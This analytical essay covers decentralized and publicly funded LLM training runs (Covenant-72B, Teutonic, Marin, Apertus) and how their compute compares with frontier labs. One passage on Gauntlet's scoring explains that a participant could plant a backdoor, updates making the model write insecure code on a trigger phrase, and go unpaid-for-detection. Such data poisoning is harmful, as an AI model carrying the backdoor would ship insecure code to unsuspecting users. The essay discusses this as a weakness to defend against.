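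The number of copies of the model matters more than the number of chips, so 160 chips work better split among 20 participants with eight each than among 160 participants with one each. Larger participants also have an advantage in memory. Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which no ordinary home has. In practice, the run connected small professional installations.

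To train a frontier model the size of Kimi K3, each participant would need about 45 terabytes of memory (16 bytes for each of the model's 2.8 trillion weights), or roughly twenty servers with eight B300s each. With Covenant's compression, each message would be about 77 gigabytes. A participant would need an hour and a half to upload it at 110 Mbps and more than six hours to download 19 others at 500 Mbps. On a 10-gigabit business line, the downloads would take about 20 minutes, so small data centres could manage the traffic, though homes could not.

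People with smaller machines would have to split the model. Since K3 has many experts, one way might be to put different experts on different machines, which researchers have experimented with. But nobody has shown that this works over the internet for a model anywhere near K3's size.

The loss of quality has looked acceptable so far. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on Epoch's capabilities index, similar to a small Qwen model that Alibaba trained at around the same time with about as much compute. Epoch expects that developers could combine the methods to train much larger models, though not all of the methods will work at scale. It doubts that bandwidth will be the main limit soon.

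### The same methods inside one company

Large companies developed some of these methods and use them for different reasons. DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo both came from Google. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (April 2026), also from Google, describes the next version, which is mainly meant to keep a very large run going when chips fail. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run with 2.4 million chips has a failure about every 13 seconds, and in ordinary training one failure can stop every chip.

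Decoupled DiLoCo divides the chips into groups, or *learners*, that never wait for one another. Each learner trains its own copy of the model and sends fragments of it to a central program, the *syncer*. The syncer waits only until a minimum number of learners have reported. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer for others to join. It then averages the fragments and sends the result back. Fast learners read more text between exchanges, so the syncer gives each one a weight of

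tokens read × (tokens read ÷ steps taken)

A learner has more influence if it has processed more text, and more still if it processed that text in large batches. If a learner fails, the others continue, and it catches up when it returns.

The team simulated chip failures in a system of 2.4 million chips. Ordinary training did useful work 18% of the time, or 40% if it could continue without the broken sections. With 16 learners, the figure was 86%. The team ran its experiments on only thousands of chips and reduced the amount of data per step to imitate the simulated failures.

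The method also saves bandwidth. NeuronFeed's *google deepmind unveils decoupled diloco for distributed ai training* reports that eight data centres needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. In one run, Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this model was as good as one trained in a single data centre.

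Companies can also avoid the problem by building faster links. Epoch AI estimates that a 4,800-kilometre fibre network linking 23 American sites would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. The sites could then exchange full gradients at every step in about a quarter of a second, without the loss that comes from each site training alone. NVIDIA has trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at more than 96% of the speed of a single site. *multicluster training* quotes Microsoft's Scott Guthrie describing a network that carries up to 400 terabits per second between the company's AI data centres, more than six million times the speed of the home connections in Epoch AI's calculation.

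A company that owns all the sites can choose whichever arrangement is cheapest: one huge data centre, several connected by fast fibre, or several that exchange data less often over slower links. Independent owners usually have to take the last option because they can't afford cables like Google's. They still benefit from Google's research, as Prime Intellect did when it adopted DiLoCo.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests that separate nations or organisations could use Decoupled DiLoCo to pool their data centres. This is technically possible, but they would have to agree on who runs the syncer, since whoever does can stop the run or exclude a member. They would also have to trust one another, because the syncer averages whatever the learners send. That is safe enough when Google owns all the learners, but in a shared run a member could send a false update to damage the model, and Google's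 published procedure has no step to catch it.

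## How people outside states and large companies organize a training run

An open network, unlike Google, has to check each update because anyone can join, including people who want to damage the model or collect pay for doing nothing. It also has to give strangers a reason to lend expensive chips. The organisers of Covenant-72B used one system, Gauntlet, for both purposes. Research collectives know their members, so they need such checks less, but they depend on someone giving them a large computer.

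### How Gauntlet scored and paid strangers

The Covenant run took place on Bittensor, a network with its own cryptocurrency, TAO. Bittensor hosts many projects, called *subnets*, and issues new tokens to the people who do each project's work. It records these people's scores on a *blockchain*, a public ledger that many computers keep copies of. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) first used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion weights. They later adapted Gauntlet for Covenant-72B.

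Nobody had to apply to take part. A newcomer opened an online storage account and posted its location and a key for reading it on the blockchain, according to templarresearch's *Checkpoint One*, from the organisers' newsletter. Each round then went as follows:

1. Participants trained on their own machines and uploaded their changes to the model, Δ, within a short window. Late uploads did not count.
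2. A *validator*, someone who runs the scoring software, made quick checks on many participants. Their files had to have the right format, and their copies of the model had to be close to the shared one.
3. The validator picked a few participants at random for a fuller test. It applied a scaled-down version of each one's changes to a copy of the model, θ, and measured how far the prediction error, L, fell on random training text:

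   loss score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

4. The validator measured the same thing on text that it had assigned to that participant for the round, and compared the two results.
5. It combined everything into one score per participant and posted the scores to the blockchain, which determined everyone's pay.

The factor β keeps the test step small, because a single participant's changes are much noisier than the average of many. Even so, loss scores vary a lot from round to round, and in the first run the validators could test only five participants at a time. They therefore used the scores only to rank the participants they had just tested. They then calculated a long-term rating from these ranks, using a method for rating players of multiplayer games.

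The assigned text helps to catch copying. Participants can read one another's uploads, so one could submit someone else's changes, which would reduce the error just as well. But a participant who trained on the assigned text should improve the model more on that text than on random text. The validator scores each comparison +1 if that happens and −1 if it does not, and keeps a running average, μ. An honest participant who passes 80% of the comparisons ends up with a μ of about 0.6, while a copier passes about half and ends up near zero. In the first version, each failed quick check also multiplied μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut it by about three-quarters.

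A participant's score is μ times the long-term rating. To turn scores into shares of the pay, the validator subtracts the lowest score from each and squares the result:

share = (score − lowest score)² ÷ sum of the same quantity for all participants

Three participants with scores of 1, 2 and 4 would receive nothing, 10% and 90%. Lidin and colleagues chose the square so that someone with ten chips would earn more by combining them into one strong participant than by registering ten weak ones. This suits the training method, which loses efficiency as the number of copies of the model grows, but it also favors people who own a lot of hardware.

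A high scorer could earn far more than other participants, but in each round the system gave equal weight to the updates it selected and ignored the rest. In the Covenant-72B run, Lidin and colleagues also rescaled the updates relative to their median size so that nobody could dominate a round by sending very large values. Each round used about 17 updates on average, so one selected participant had roughly 6% of the influence over the model.

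These limits reduce the harm one bad update can do, but they don't make the system safe against a patient attacker. Lidin and colleagues (2025) concede that the scoring may fail to detect some malicious behaviour, and that a participant can send one harmful update before its score falls. The tests measure only how well the model predicts ordinary text. Someone might submit updates that teach the model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and Gauntlet would probably pay for them as long as they improved the model's predictions elsewhere.

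The money for training came from issuing new tokens. This lets a network pay for training without customers, a company's budget or a state grant. But the tokens have value only while investors want them, and participants buy or rent their chips with ordinary money, so a fall in the token's price can suddenly make the same work unprofitable.

### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, a month after announcing the finished model. Its founder, Sam Dare, wrote that the network's central promise, that no single entity controls it, was "a lie". Officially, three people jointly hold the keys needed to upgrade the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports Dare's claim that Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's founders, controlled all three and made changes whenever he liked.

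Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant by stopping the flow of new tokens to its subnets, taking away its power to moderate its own discussion channels, and selling large amounts of tokens during disputes to put pressure on the company. Dare and Steeves had co-authored the first Gauntlet paper.

Steeves replied indirectly, without addressing these claims. He wrote that the episode would produce the first subnets to run "headless", without an owner in charge. He also promised a rule tying ownership of a subnet to how long a team committed its tokens. Mark Jeffrey of the Bittensor Fund, an investor, said that the network was much more than one subnet.

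TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement. Dare sold about 37,000 TAO, worth roughly $10 million, according to *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run*, a blog post by BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to blockchain developers. Both men had a lot of money at stake, which is a reason to treat their accounts with caution.

Some evidence supports Steeves. BlockEden.xyz reports that participants restarted all three of Covenant's subnets from public code after the company left, so the company could not end the project by leaving. But the restart doesn't answer Dare's most serious accusation. If one person could stop the payments, he could remove most participants' reason to contribute, however many there were and wherever they lived.

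Several people and companies had this kind of power over the Covenant-72B run or the subnet it used:

| What the run needed | Who controlled it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| A list of selected updates and a reliable copy of the model | The validator with the largest deposit of tokens, in the published design | Exclude participants, or give newcomers a false copy |
| File storage | Cloudflare | Close the accounts |
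| Training settings | Covenant AI | Change how everyone trained, as it did late in the run |
| New tokens | Steeves, according to Dare | Stop paying participants |
| Upgrades to the network | Three key holders | Change the rules |
| The subnet's owner key | Dare | Take money out of its token pool, according to Steeves |

Lidin and colleagues wrote that later versions could split the leading validator's job among several people. Decisions about training settings are harder to share, because someone has to notice that the model has stopped improving and choose a remedy that everyone will apply.

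Ten days after the split, Steeves proposed a way to stop other teams from leaving so suddenly. Owners would lock up tokens for months or years, and their voting power would shrink every 30 days if they did not renew the commitment. This would make a quick exit expensive. BlockEden.xyz points out that it would also give the most power to people who can afford to lock up the most tokens.

### What became of the trillion-parameter run

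Steeves relaunched Covenant's main subnet as Teutonic on 13 April. He told the subnet's community that it would train a model with a trillion weights, according to *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, an article on TAO Daily, a site that promotes Bittensor. BlockEden.xyz reported that the run would take place in the second half of May. By August, Teutonic had produced a model with 8.6 billion weights, less than a hundredth of that size and about an eighth the size of Covenant-72B.

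Teutonic also replaced Gauntlet. Steeves, who says he wrote the original version of Covenant's mechanism, criticised it for forcing everyone onto the same hardware. In the new system, the best model so far is the "king". Anyone can download it, train it further by any method and submit the result as a challenger. TAO Daily reports that whoever made the king receives all of the subnet's new tokens until a challenger beats it.

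The evaluator tests both models on the same passages of text and subtracts the challenger's prediction error from the king's on each one. It recalculates the average difference on 10,000 random resamples of the passages to estimate how much of the improvement could be luck. The challenger wins only if a very cautious estimate of its advantage is above a set threshold. Between 2 June and 10 August, 203 of 2,163 challengers won, according to *Teutonic-I 10B*, dendriteholdings' download page for the model.

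The results look good for such a small model. Teutonic-I beat Covenant-72B on ten of eleven tests, and it scored 75% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against Covenant-72B's 67%. But nobody has independently reproduced these scores. The developers have not identified the datasets used in the competition or documented any check for test questions in the training data. Challengers could train on any data they liked, so some may have used material close to the tests, deliberately or not.

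In Teutonic, each challenger trains a complete model alone, whereas Covenant pooled computing power. About nine in ten challengers contributed nothing to the final model, though their owners still paid for the chips. At the usual 16 bytes per weight, training Teutonic-I takes about 140 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one Nvidia B300. For a model with a trillion weights, every challenger would need 16 terabytes, or about seven servers with eight B300s each. The competition may be a good way to find better data and training tricks, but people with small machines could not use it to build a frontier-sized model together.

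Teutonic did try a larger model along the way. In TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer*, Steeves announces a model with 24 billion weights that runs its computation through the same layers several times. It would still have been a fortieth of the promised size.

### From volunteers to an open lab

Research collectives began without tokens or strangers' hardware. EleutherAI started in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted an open counterpart to GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through its own service. They assembled a large public collection of training text, the Pile, and trained a model with 6 billion weights in 2021 and one with 20 billion in 2022. Google lent the chips for the smaller model, and CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, supplied them for the larger one.

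BigScience, a year-long project coordinated by the company Hugging Face, was much bigger. More than a thousand researchers worked on BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that covers 46 human languages. They divided into working groups for data, design, evaluation and legal questions. France let them use Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, where they trained the model on 384 chips for about three and a half months in 2022. The training data came to 366 billion tokens, so the formula C = 6 × N × D gives about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. BigScience had a fixed end date and a grant for one large run, and it did not train a larger successor.

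Marin is an attempt to make this kind of work permanent. David Hall and Percy Liang started it at Stanford University in 2024. Its early runs depended on a few people and whatever chips Google could spare. When the team began training a model with 32 billion weights in June 2025, it had one full-time engineer, helped by a few doctoral students when they had time away from their dissertations, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

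That run started on chips that Google could take back at any moment. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, recalls that sudden jumps in the model's error made the run too much for one person to manage, and the team had to change the design and move to more stable hardware. The model was good, but Hall concluded that the project had reached the limit of what one employee and borrowed machines could do. Marin then joined Open Athena, a non-profit that brings advanced AI to universities, and within a year it had ten full-time staff.

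### Marin's 535-billion-parameter run

After two models of intermediate size, the team moved on to its largest, which has 535 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, the charity of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, donated the chips for this run, and CoreWeave hosted them. According to 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, the planned run would take about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about seven times as much as BLOOM took.

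Collectives had already published training logs and intermediate versions of models, but Marin's staff went further and worked in public from the start. They posted their plans, code, data recipe and failed experiments on the code-sharing site GitHub, and anyone could watch the model's error change while it trained. So outsiders could point out mistakes and learn from the project even if the run failed.

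The team also published a forecast before it had the result. It trained four smaller models, with 1.6 to 27.7 billion weights, fitted a curve to how their error fell as compute grew, and extended the curve to the full run. The smaller models took only about 1% of the full run's compute. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports that the forecast was for a score on Paloma, a standard test of how well a model predicts text from many sources, and was based on runs 300 times smaller than the full one. The team expected to do at least as well as the forecast because it would keep improving the model during the run.

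A public forecast stops a team from lowering its target afterwards and gives a donor some idea of what a large gift will buy. It also tests whether the team understands its own method. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Marin's two previous large models each finished within 1% of their predicted error. This is a good result but less exact than it sounds, because on the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, lowering the error by 1% takes about 20% more compute.

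Dial, who led the design, says the gift affected his choices. The team received 768 Nvidia GB200 chips on 15 July and wanted the best model it could make by December. It allowed about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 for delays. Every week, the staff asked whether another week of tuning would speed up training enough to make up for starting later.

Groups outside states and large companies mostly chose designs close to ones that had already worked. Dial reasons that a commercial model is worth little unless it is among the best, so its makers may have to take risks. A model meant to bring open research closer to the frontier loses value only gradually if it falls short. For Marin, the worst outcome was a run that failed or did not finish in time.

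Marin's team spent the month before launch looking for unknown faults. In about one run in ten, an error in a calculation split across several chips corrupted the model's final layer about once every 10,000 steps. In another test, raising one setting by 20% made training increasingly unstable. Large companies have found and fixed many such problems privately, so other teams have to discover them again. Marin's public records should save the next open project some of that work.

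Training began in August. In early September, Hall described it as almost boring because the results were close to the forecast and the system recovered from hardware failures by itself. Marin finished pre-training on 5 November, ahead of the planned date of 1 December, after training the model on 18 trillion tokens. A collective with ten full-time staff can therefore manage a run of this size if someone supplies the chips.

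The model still needs post-training, where Marin has been weaker, before it can serve as a good assistant or agent. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that the team's previous model, Snowball, which has 67 billion weights, was nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Those models are also behind the closed frontier. Feuer writes that very little good data for reinforcement learning is public and that the open software for it is immature. Other young AI companies buy private data and hire large engineering teams to build their own tools.

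Marin also relies on others for its pre-training data. The team began with 152 open datasets containing about 25 trillion tokens, but most of that text came from a handful of labs (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). If those labs stopped publishing, the team could keep using what it has downloaded, but someone else would have to pay to collect and clean newer text.

Anyone can follow and discuss the work, but Open Athena employs all the full-time engineers, and Hall credits individual staff members with the main decisions about design and data. This is less democratic than a vote of all contributors, but it avoids the kind of dispute that broke up Covenant and Bittensor, because it is clear who is in charge. Outsiders who disagree with a decision can copy the code, data recipe and saved versions of the model and continue on their own, though they would still need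 hundreds of advanced chips.

### Models trained on public machines

Universities and non-profits can also turn to governments for chips. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, the Swiss national model, in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice as much as Marin's run. Apertus has far fewer weights in total than Marin's model, but it uses all of them for every token.

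The European Union is supporting a larger open model, with at least 400 billion weights, and chose the EUROPA consortium to build it. The consortium consists of the company Domyn and two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes tests with a version of about 952 billion weights on JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany.

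JUPITER is a general-purpose scientific supercomputer shared by hundreds of projects. Its connections between servers are 36 times slower than those between each AI chip and the ordinary processor beside it. At first, each AI chip processed only 90 tokens per second. The team raised this to about 1,300 by storing some intermediate results in the ordinary processors' memory and reducing the traffic between servers.

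These were tests of training speed. A complete run on the 18 trillion tokens that Marin used would take almost fourteen months on the 384 chips that hold one copy of the model, at 1,300 tokens per second per chip. EUROPA could finish sooner by training several copies in parallel, but it would need a larger share of a machine that many other scientists also want to use.

| Run | Who supplied the chips | Who decided how to train | What could stop the work |
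|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Paid strangers | Covenant AI | Loss of token payments, storage or the leading validator |
| Teutonic-I | Paid strangers | Each challenger | Loss of token payments |
| BLOOM | France | BigScience's working groups | Loss of computer time |
| Marin 535B | The Huang Foundation, through CoreWeave | Open Athena's staff | Withdrawal of the gift, or an order to CoreWeave |
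| Apertus | Switzerland | Public universities | Loss of computer time |
| EUROPA's model | The European Union and its member states | The consortium, within the EU's conditions | Loss of computer time |

Once published, a state-funded model such as Apertus is as free of state control as any other open-weight model. But a government that owns the supercomputer decides whether anyone can use it to train a successor, and can attach conditions. The EU requires EUROPA's model to support all 24 official EU languages and comply with the EU's AI law. It currently also wants the model to be open. If a later model were very good at cyberattacks, the governments paying for it might decide not to release its weights.

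Public funding could still contribute to frontier AI without a leading state if several governments independently funded strong models and published them. No single government could then cut off everyone's supply of new models by withdrawing from its own project. This would work only if the models reached the frontier and the governments kept publishing them even when a model offered them a military or commercial advantage.

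Privately funded training runs are also subject to state power. The Huang Foundation's support for Marin covers about a year of computing, but CoreWeave has to obey American law, so a court or government order could stop a run there the same day. People elsewhere could continue from the last version Marin had published if they could find enough chips outside American control.

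## How much computing power such developers can gather

Covenant AI paid strangers to use their chips, and a foundation donated Marin's chips. A project aiming for the frontier by either method would need hundreds or thousands of times as many chips, and a few large companies own most of the world's supply.

### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total AI chip sales by then at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Perhaps 16 million of these were running, because new chips take months to install.

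The owners and users of AI chips are often different companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1 million and xAI, now part of SpaceX, 0.6 million. Some of these figures are rough, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. The five estimates total about 6 million, well under half of the chips in operation. Companies used the rest to recommend videos and advertisements, run open-weight models or serve smaller developers.

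Few owners have enough of those chips to lend outsiders the compute for a whole frontier run. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own data centres that could deliver the necessary compute, even if they spread the work over many locations.

The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee now holds the record, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

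China has nothing close to this. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest. They identified the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much power the servers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales records to estimate which chips filled the buildings. They put the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2. The true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the higher number is only an eighth of Colossus 2.

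| Site or project | Who owns or supplied the chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1.1 million |
| Prometheus | Meta | 1 million (projection for October 2026) |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1 million (projection for November 2026) |
| Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | Possibly ByteDance | 123,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 |
| Marin's 535B run | The Huang Foundation | About 1,900 |
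| Covenant-72B | Paid strangers | About 340 |

The figure for Bayin Ulanqab comes from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. The last two rows use Cottier and Bye's conversion, which counts one Nvidia B200 chip as about 2.5 H100s. Marin's figure is based on 768 chips, and Covenant's on 17 participants with eight chips each. Some participants may have had more, so Covenant's figure of 340 is probably a little low. Colossus 2 is about 14 times the size of Horinger, nearly 600 times the size of Marin's cluster and some 3,000 times the size of Covenant's network.

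### The runs on one scale

The largest run on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column of the table below shows how long Colossus 2 would take to do each run's arithmetic at 40% of its peak speed. In practice, a small model could not keep a million chips busy, so the times only illustrate the difference in scale.

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's compute as a multiple | Time on Colossus 2 |
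|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 | 2 minutes |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 | 18 minutes |
| Marin 535B (2026) | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 190 | 1.7 hours |
| Apertus (2025) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 80 | 4 hours |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 8 | 42 hours |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 13 days |

Grok 4 is now an old point of comparison. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest runs of December 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which Colossus 2 could supply in a little over four months. That would be ten thousand times the compute used for Covenant-72B, whereas Grok 4 used a thousand times as much. This is an extrapolation, because the leading companies rarely publish the compute behind their models. Epoch AI labels even its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as speculative.

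The largest training run does not always produce the best model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that people did not find Grok 4 much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, though xAI had pre-trained it on more data than any other model. If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, OpenAI trained it with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute, which is still about 140 times what Covenant-72B used and 24 times what Marin's model used.

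The largest training runs by collectives and public projects have grown more slowly than those at the frontier. Apertus used 16 times as much compute as BLOOM, which BigScience finished three years earlier. That is growth of about 2.4-fold a year, while the frontier grew fivefold a year. Marin's run, a year after Apertus, was smaller, though Open Athena calls it the largest open and live training run in history ("live" means that the public could watch). To match Grok 4's compute in the 80 days Marin's run took, a donor would have to give about 140,000 chips of the same kind instead of 768.

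### When the lines would cross

Decentralized runs have grown faster. Brukhman (2026), in *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, argues that decentralized training is an overlooked third competitor in the race between the United States and China, and that it is catching up. The best support for this comes from Epoch AI's December 2025 study. The largest decentralized projects grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or about 20-fold a year by Epoch AI's estimate.

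If one quantity is behind another but growing faster, the time it needs to catch up is

t = ln(gap) ÷ ln(ratio of the growth rates)

With a thousandfold gap, and growth of 20× against 5× a year, the ratio is 4:

t = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 6.9 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold. Either way, decentralized training would catch up around 2031. But if decentralized runs grew only 10-fold a year, the ratio of the two growth rates would be 2 and the wait would double to ten years. At fivefold growth, they would never catch up. The wait depends much more on the growth rate than on the size of the gap. At the 20-fold rate, a gap of 10,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold adds less than two years.

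There are good reasons to doubt the 20-fold rate. It is measured from tiny experiments in 2020, and a tiny project can grow a thousandfold by moving from a few hobbyists' machines to a few hundred rented data-centre chips, but it can do so only once. Growth between the most recent large runs was also slower. The model Covenant AI announced in March 2026 used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which finished 15 or 16 months earlier, in late November 2024. That is about fivefold a year, no faster than the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and someone may be preparing a larger one, but Teutonic, which replaced Covenant's project on Bittensor, does not pool chips at all.

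### How large a network could become

To judge how long decentralized training could keep growing fast, Epoch AI compared it with a volunteer project, a cryptocurrency and the world's stock of idle chips.

Folding@home asks volunteers to let their computers simulate how proteins move, which helps researchers find drugs. At its peak, its volunteers supplied 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. A network that kept this up for 100 days would perform

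2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about as much computing power as companies used for GPT-4 and the other leading models of its generation, and eight times as much as Marin's run, but only a twenty-fifth of what was used for Grok 4. Even this overstates what volunteers could contribute to training. Folding@home can use almost any machine because it gives each one its own small job, while most home computers lack the memory to hold a large model for training. Volunteers also can't be expected to sustain the record rate for 100 days.

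Bitcoin shows how much equipment strangers will buy when a network pays them. *Miners* run machines that compete to solve numerical puzzles, and the network rewards the winners with new coins. Epoch AI estimated that this equipment cost nearly $30 billion by multiplying the network's speed, about 943 exahashes per second, by a mining company's cost of roughly $30 million for each exahash per second. That money could build an AI data centre that draws about a gigawatt and train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

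The comparison with Bitcoin miners is only about money, because their chips can do only one kind of calculation and couldn't be used to train AI. The leading labs' budgets have been growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would spend as much in nine months as all the Bitcoin miners' equipment is worth. A training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have been much larger than any known run in December 2025, but if the fivefold trend has held, the largest runs are already bigger.

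A training network also probably could not attract as much money as Bitcoin. Anyone can check the solution to a Bitcoin puzzle almost instantly, and the work never ends. Checking contributions to a training run requires an elaborate scoring system, and the contributors do not automatically have anything to sell when the run is over. If they publish the weights, other companies can sell access to the model without paying them.

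Idle chips are the largest potential source. In December 2025 the biggest single site had less than 2% of the world's AI compute, so even a small share of the rest would be enough for a very large training run. If organisers obtained 5% of the chips not held by the five largest owners, they would have about 290,000 H100-equivalents. Running for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, these would perform about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the compute used to train Grok 4.

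The network would waste much of that compute, though. If each participant had eight B200s, there would be about 14,500 participants. By Epoch AI's naive formula for the efficiency lost in scattered training, they would need 6.5 times as much compute as a single cluster, so they would have the equivalent of about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With 145 participants of 800 chips each, the factor would fall to 2.6, but participants that size are data-centre businesses and will want to be paid.

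The price would be high. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of SpaceX's Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, an older site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, 100 days would cost about $4 billion. Anthropic may be paying a premium because it needs the chips urgently, so a patient buyer might pay less. Even at a quarter of Anthropic's rate, 100 days would cost a hundred times the $10 million or so of tokens that Covenant's founder sold when he left Bittensor. Idle chips were also becoming harder to find, and Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

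Based on Folding@home and Bitcoin, Epoch AI concluded that decentralized networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger and train models with 50 to 5,000 times more compute. It also concluded that fast growth could last another three to six years, which looks too long. At 20-fold growth a year, the compute used in a run would increase 50-fold in 16 months and 5,000-fold in less than three years. Growth could last six years only if it were much slower, and decentralized runs would then take longer to catch up.

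If everything went well, a decentralized run might reach Bitcoin's scale, 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, in late 2028. By then, if the frontier kept growing fivefold a year, it would be at about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, thirty times as much. Epoch AI's main conclusion, that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade, therefore seems right, and perhaps even slightly optimistic about their prospects.

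Waiting longer is not a way around the shortage of chips. At the speed of Marin's run, a model with Grok 4's compute would take about 40 years. Long runs also lose out to later ones that use better methods and chips. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, and that the computing speed a dollar buys rises 1.35-fold. Together these make a training budget about four times as effective each year, which is a continuous growth rate of g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4. Suppose that a team must finish by a certain date and can choose when to start. A run of length L gets L years of computing, but with methods and chips that are L years old at the end, so its value is proportional to

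L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g, or about 0.71 years. A team that would need longer than eight or nine months should start later.

### What could slow the leaders down

The same limit applies to the largest companies. They have been making their training runs about 1.4 times longer each year, and on that trend they would reach the limit around 2027. Without longer runs, their fivefold annual growth would drop to about 3.6-fold. A decentralized effort that grew 10-fold a year would then close a thousandfold gap in under seven years instead of ten.

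Money may be a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the five largest cloud companies were on course, by the third quarter of 2026, to be spending more on equipment than their operations brought in. They can borrow for a while, but spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. The computing capacity that chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than this by taking a larger share of the total. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, their share would rise from about 20% to 80% in five years, after which their compute could grow only as fast as the industry's.

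There may be a technical limit too. As a company adds chips to a training run, each chip spends more of its time moving data and less on arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that, with the technology of the time, three-month runs would become inefficient beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. On the fivefold trend, frontier runs would reach that size in late 2027. The estimate is about two years old, and companies can raise the limit by processing more text in each update, so larger runs are more likely to become expensive than impossible.

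None of this clearly helps outsiders, because they use the same chips. If chip makers cannot meet demand, they will usually serve companies with long contracts and large deposits before a network that pays in tokens. In the illustration above, the compute outside OpenAI and Anthropic would still grow about 2.3-fold a year. That would leave plenty of chips, but a decentralized network could grow 10-fold a year only by outbidding the other buyers.

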